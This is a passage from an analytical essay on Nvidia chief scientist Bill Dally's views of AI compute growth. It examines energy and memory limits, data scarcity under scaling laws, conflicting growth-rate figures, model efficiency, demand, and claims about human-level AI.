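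The link between distance and energy is the closest thing to a physical limit in Dally's account. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, which takes energy ½CV². The capacitance C grows with the length of the wire, so better circuit design can't eliminate the energy needed to send a bit over a distance. But engineers can lower the voltage V, and halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. Dally's slides give a practical minimum of about 0.5 volts, because chips become too slow below that, and he says chips are already roughly there.

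Sending data as light through optical fibres avoids most of this energy use. Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, a company that develops optical connections, told the workshop in November 2024 that the energy these connections use doesn't depend on distance. He expected manufacturers to need another two to three years before the technology could have a large-scale impact. Dally said that connection speeds had plateaued and that optics was one possible way to increase them further. Optics could therefore reduce the energy used for communication between racks, but data would still have to travel over wires within each chip.

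### Memory on top of the GPU

Nvidia's GPUs now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Dally said at GTC that most of the energy used to read DRAM goes into moving each bit from its storage cell to the GPU's pins. If Nvidia put the DRAM directly on top of the GPU, the bits would travel down through the stack instead. He expects this design to provide ten times the bandwidth for the same power.

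More memory bandwidth would help the decode stage most. In his 2023 slides, Dally compared Nvidia's Hopper GPU with a version that had ten times the memory bandwidth, running a model of 20 billion parameters. The higher-bandwidth version was 3.6 times faster with large batches and 8.9 times faster at 20 milliseconds per token.

The claim about power is more optimistic than the measurements. *Tasa* (2025), a paper on cooling stacked chips, cites an existing stacked DRAM that uses 0.88 picojoules per bit, while HBM3 uses 4.35 times as much. At ten times HBM3's bandwidth, the stacked DRAM would draw more than twice HBM3's power. Fetching a 4.5-bit weight from it would take about 4 picojoules, as much energy as 400 multiply-adds. Stacking makes each read use less energy, but operators would still need batching to save energy.

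Dally said at the 2024 workshop that stacking limits memory capacity, complicates the power supply and makes the chip harder to cool. Simulations from the Belgian research centre imec support his concern about heat. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU with DRAM lying flat on top would peak at 121.7 °C. Manufacturers usually rate DRAM for no more than 85 to 105 °C, because its cells lose their charge faster when hot.

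Turning the DRAM chips upright, with silicon strips between them to carry away heat, lowered the peak temperature to 103.4 °C. Copper or diamond strips work better, and one taller stack with diamond stayed at 86.9 °C. The upright design also offered 58.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, seven times Blackwell's. It had 202 GB of memory, slightly more than the 192 GB in Nvidia's B200, so stacking need not reduce capacity. But more DRAM makes the stack hotter. With copper strips, doubling the memory from 337 to 674 GB raised the peak from 100.2 to 118.7 °C.

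Chen and colleagues tested speed only for training, where more bandwidth soon stopped helping because arithmetic became the limit. A chip made for decode could use the extra bandwidth and run cooler. Ma and Patterson point out that decode needs so little arithmetic that engineers could lower the clock speed and voltage of the processor under the memory. That design would conflict with Dally's preference for one programmable GPU for every task, since the slower processor would be poor at prefill and training.

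Cost may be as hard a problem as heat. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM got cheaper until demand pushed up all memory prices in 2026. Engineers are also finding it harder to fit more data on each DRAM chip. The last fourfold increase in capacity took more than ten years, compared with three to six for earlier ones.

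They suggest storing weights in stacks of flash memory, which hold about ten times as much as HBM at a similar bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but weights don't change during inference. They estimate that a flash stack may draw up to twice as much power as an HBM stack, but using flash would let operators run large models on fewer GPUs.

The largest models won't fit on a single chip even with stacked DRAM, according to *DeepStack* (2026), a study of stacked-memory processors. Operators will still have to divide those models among many chips, so Nvidia can't solve the communication problem with better memory alone.

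In *Energy Inefficiencies in Datacenter Computing*, Torrellas (2025) recommends minimising data movement, as Dally does, but calls for a move away from "the current wasteful GPU path" towards a mix of specialised processors. Nvidia has started to mix processors too. It sells Groq 3 LPX racks to work alongside Rubin, and projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times Blackwell's output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models.

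### Electricity supply

An audience member in Singapore asked Dally whether computing has a "glass ceiling" in energy efficiency. His answer is not in the free part of the published transcript, but NUS Computing's report on the event quotes him as saying of energy that "there's still substantial room to do better." He was bolder in his 2023 slides, which end with "several orders of magnitude left, but it's getting harder". In 2024 he was more cautious, forecasting only a further tenfold gain from hardware.

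Greater efficiency may not reduce the total electricity that AI uses. At the workshop, Dally agreed that AI already shows the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use and demand grows so much that total consumption rises. Nvidia's *Every Watt Counts* (2026) reports that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the latest Blackwell racks, in preview results for one model at 160 tokens per second per user. It also acknowledges that total electricity use is growing with demand.

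Dally regards electricity supply as a problem of where and how quickly companies can build. He warned the workshop that the United States adds generating capacity more slowly than some other countries and that this threatens its dominance in AI. He expected data centers to go to places with cheap power, such as west Texas, or to regions with money or fewer regulatory hurdles, such as the Middle East and South America. He reasoned that data is easier to move than electricity.

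Moving data centers helps only while there is spare power somewhere. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU including its share of the site's other power use. Another 10-million-fold increase in training compute would take about 1.3 billion GPUs, even after seven more doublings in GPU performance. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 3.2 terawatts, which is close to the average output of all the world's power stations.

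## Scaling laws, scarce data and more efficient models

Another 10-million-fold increase in training compute would take far more data as well as more chips and electricity. Dally gives numbers to support his claim that demand for compute keeps growing, but he has only asked where the data will come from, without offering an answer.

### Why larger models need more data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure how well each predicts the next token, and fit a curve to the results. DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, together with a model called Chinchilla:

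L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The next term is the error from having too small a model, and the last is the error from having too little data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. DeepMind found that the error for a given budget is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

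If engineers follow this rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a 10-million-fold increase in compute needs about 3,200 times as much text. Dally's 2024 slides list 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3, so the next increase of that size would need about 47,000 trillion. A common estimate of the usable public stock of human-written text is 300 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, training would use up that stock less than four years after Llama 3, or around 2028.

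In the formula, Chinchilla's model-size term is about 0.08 and its data term about 0.16. Without more data, even an infinitely large model would therefore remove only about a third of the error above the floor. Other researchers have refitted the formula and got different constants, so the exact share is uncertain.

The 20-to-1 rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects many users will train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The growth in inference that Dally predicts would therefore make data scarcer.

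At GTC in March 2026, Dally asked Google's Jeff Dean what could make up for a shortage of new data. Dean proposed learning more from each piece of data. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, he suggested that a model could take actions or predict answers in some environment and then go back to learning, instead of training on the whole internet in one go.

The idea is Dean's, but it would help Dally's case, because a model that practises in an environment uses compute to generate its own training data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero already worked this way. Epoch AI notes that most of the training compute for the AlphaGo systems went into simulated games. Many useful tasks, though, lack the automatic check that Go's clear winner provides.

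Dally also asked how close the industry was to a model that could run experiments, curate data and train its own successor. Dean said it was "not quite there yet", but that researchers could already describe a research area in ordinary language and let a model explore it.

### Five times a year or sixteen

Dally's growth rates don't agree. A ten-million-fold increase over ten years is 5 times a year. Over the 12 years on his 2024 slides, the same increase is 3.8 times a year, but those slides also give 40 times a year for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In *ECE 500*, a lecture at the University of Illinois, Dally put the current growth in demand for training operations at "16x per year".

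The figure of 16 may come from a chart that Nvidia has used for years. Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*, showed transformers growing 256-fold every two years, which is exactly 16-fold a year. A 2022 Nvidia presentation on Speaker Deck gives the growth as 275-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dally, 2024 slides | Leading models, 2012–2024 | 3.8 × |
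| Dally, 2024 slides | Transformers | 40 × |
| Dally, Illinois lecture | Current demand for training | 16 × |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5 × |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 × |

The last row is the current measurement in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Epoch AI explained most of the gap in an earlier analysis. The first transformers were small compared with the largest AI systems of their day, and their makers closed the distance quickly by spending more. Language models caught up with the largest systems around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and their growth slowed to about 5 times a year. A trend line through all transformers includes the catch-up years, so it is too steep to use for a forecast.

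Dally's own total supports the lower rate. On his slides, compute grew 3-fold a year before transformers, or 729-fold from 2012 to 2018. To reach 10 million-fold by 2024, it had to grow another 13,700-fold in six years, or 4.9-fold a year. Growth of 40-fold a year would have multiplied it by 4 billion in those six years alone.

The higher rate also doesn't fit recent models. If compute had grown 16-fold a year after GPT-4, a model released in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, would have used about 25 times as much compute as Grok 4.

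Dally's "demand" could cover more than the largest training run, since companies also train more models and run more experiments. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The total computing power used for training couldn't grow 16-fold a year for long if chip supply grows that slowly.

Even fivefold growth is twice as fast as the growth in chip sales. Leading labs can sustain the faster rate for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can expand.

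### The same accuracy with less work

Dally expects better models to partly make up for any hardware shortage. His oldest example in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that beat its rival VGG with about a tenth of the operations. Both competed in 2014, and VGG came second in classification, though Dally remembered them as winning in successive years.

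GoogLeNet saves computation by compressing data before the steps that need many multiplications. In one of its blocks, using a 5 × 5 filter to turn 192 channels of image data directly into 32 would take 153,600 multiplications at each position. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 channels to 16 and applies the filter to those. The two steps together take 15,872 multiplications, about a tenth as many.

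His newer example is attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention has many parallel units called heads, and each stores its own set of numbers for every token in the KV cache. Grouped-query attention (GQA) lets several heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V3 model, compresses the sets for all heads into one short list.

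With V3's 128 heads, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, GQA with eight groups would store 2,048, and MLA stores 576.

MLA mainly saves memory, though Dally said it reduced the arithmetic in attention "quite a bit". During decode, each of V3's heads works directly on the compressed list, which takes about four times as much arithmetic as standard attention but lets the GPU read 57 times less data. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile on a GPU that spends most of decode waiting for memory.

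DeepSeek V3 also uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability.

Dally's 2024 slides describe a method that also saves data. Nvidia's Minitron team removed parts of a larger model and trained what was left to imitate the original. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 0.4 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and scored higher on all four listed benchmarks, including 36.2 against 28 on coding. However, the 0.4 trillion excludes the text used to train the larger model. The method therefore reduces the data needed to make a small model from an existing larger one, but it can't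 produce the next large model.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models came from making them larger, and the remaining third from new ideas. Dally's view that hardware and model design both matter fits this estimate better than his stricter claim that GPUs have "gated" all progress.

### Why cheaper answers might sell more chips

At a Financial Times panel in November 2025, Dally argued that Nvidia would sell more GPUs as models became more efficient, because uses that were too expensive would become affordable. He also expected demand to grow because models are getting better and people have only begun to find applications for them. He guessed that the industry had reached "maybe one percent of the ultimate demand" and concluded that there was no bubble, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

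The argument depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose a model becomes ten times cheaper to run. Total compute doubles if people then use it 20 times as much, but halves if they use it only five times as much. Dally's first trend raises demand for GPUs only if use grows by a larger factor than the cost falls.

He didn't explain how he arrived at the one percent figure or say whether he was counting users, answers or computing power. More users can account for only part of a hundredfold increase. If a tenth of the world's people used AI at the time, there would be ten times as many users if everyone used it, and each would still have to use it ten times as much.

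If he meant computing power, manufacturers could get there surprisingly soon. If chip sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, they will have increased a hundredfold about five years after the panel. One of those years has passed, which leaves a factor of 40 over the next four. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, or almost fivefold over four years, so spending would have to rise about eightfold. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year already. Eight trillion would be around 7% of the world economy's current output, which seems possible only if AI pays for itself on a huge scale.

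If he meant answers, the guess supports his argument less. In 2024 he forecast further efficiency gains of 10 times from hardware and 10 to 100 times from models. Together, these would let the same electricity supply produce 100 to 1,000 times as many answers. Operators could then meet all of the "ultimate demand" without using more power than in 2024, unless each answer takes more work.

Strong current demand doesn't show how far the market is from its limit, because fast growth is as consistent with a market at 1% of its limit as with one at 10%. On the panel, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that almost every GPU was in use, unlike the optical fibre that went unused after the dot-com boom. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion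 in 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

### Reasoning models and agents

Each answer takes more computation than it used to. A reasoning model generates intermediate text before it replies and uses that text as input for what it generates next. In Singapore, Dally distinguished a chain of thought, which follows one line, from a tree of thought, in which the model tries several alternatives and drops the weaker ones. The GPUs must generate all of the text, even though the user sees only the final answer.

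SemiAnalysis cites Nvidia's figures that a reasoning model uses 20 times as many tokens and 150 times as much compute. Each token must therefore take 7.5 times as much compute, for example because the model is larger or has a longer text to attend to. Nvidia sells chips and its figures describe a favourable case, but users do benefit from the extra compute. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

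Agents multiply the work again. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, keeps notes and uses tools such as a calculator or a database. Dally described a user leaving a problem with a team of agents that have different roles, then coming back for the result "a day later".

At 250 tokens per second, the speed Dally gave for Blackwell, an agent writing nonstop for a day produces 21.6 million tokens, as many as 43,200 chat answers of 500 tokens each. If about one request in 430 became a job of this size, total output would rise a hundredfold.

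This makes the one-percent guess much easier to believe as an estimate of what people could use. They may not pay for it, though, since the job costs tens of thousands of times as much as a chat answer at the same price per token. SemiAnalysis writes that demand for intelligence "grows to infinity" as costs fall, which can't be right for customers with finite budgets. Tools also reduce the computing needed in some cases. Dally said a "dumb" language model with a calculator does arithmetic better than a smart one without a calculator.

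### Programmable chips and the hardware lottery

Dally wants GPUs to stay programmable because model designs keep changing. Using DeepSeek V3 as an example, he warned the Singapore audience that a chip with standard attention wired into its circuits couldn't have taken full advantage of MLA when it arrived.

Dally accepts that every chip is specialised to some extent, if only in its ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic. He objects to restrictions that bring no benefit, such as limiting a chip to multiplying matrices of dimension 8. Matrix multiplication is a safe choice for a special instruction because almost every model needs it.

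In the long run, Dally would like to put configurable blocks inside the GPU. A compiler would run part of each program on the ordinary processors and turn the rest into custom circuits. He said the core of a custom chip can be designed in an afternoon, and the hard part is the memory system and network around it, which the GPU would already have. He also said Nvidia has "a long way to go".

Even a programmable GPU suits some ideas better than others, an effect that Sara Hooker, then at Google, named the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. Dally welcomed this effect in Singapore, apparently because researchers judge an algorithm by how well it runs on "our GPUs", so they develop algorithms that suit GPUs and then buy more GPUs. The transcript attributes this remark to the questioner, but "our GPUs" suggests that Dally was speaking.

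The objection is that researchers may never find out how good the losing ideas were. Dally's own work on sparsity is an example. GPUs could benefit from sparsity only when the zeros followed a regular pattern, which limited the gain to a factor of 2. MLA suited GPUs better because it reduces memory traffic by doing more arithmetic, and GPUs have arithmetic capacity to spare.

Dally's history of AI also illustrates this lottery. By his account, neural networks lacked suitable hardware from the 1980s until 2012. Another good idea could now need hardware that nobody builds, and more doublings in GPU performance wouldn't necessarily help it. Nvidia has little reason to look for such hardware, so it is fair to discount Dally's "Why would we want to?" as an answer to a scientific question.

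### Human-level AI

Yann LeCun made a related objection on the November 2025 panel. He agreed that current models have enough applications to justify the investment, but he saw a bubble in the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. The Decoder quoted him as saying that AI progress is "not just a question of more infrastructure, more data, more investment". If LeCun is right, Dally can be correct about chip demand without the extra chips bringing human-level AI any closer.

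Dally declined to give a date for human-level AI and called it the wrong question. He said the aim is to help people rather than replace them, and he isn't sure AI will ever match human creativity and empathy. He forecasts more doublings in computing but doesn't tie them to a level of intelligence.

In his Senate testimony, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, Dally (2023) said that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not which new abilities come with a lower error. He also called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", because an AI can do only what people train it to do. That argument is hard to reconcile with capabilities its makers didn't expect. According to Tiber Creek Group (2023), he clarified under questioning that he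 didn't mean autonomous systems in general.

Another member of the 2025 panel disagreed with Dally about the limits of AI, seeing no conceptual reason why machines couldn't eventually do nearly everything people do. He said companies' efforts to have AI carry out AI research could "unlock many other things". If those efforts succeed, better model designs could arrive faster than new generations of Nvidia GPUs, and the pace of progress would depend less on the doublings Dally is counting on.
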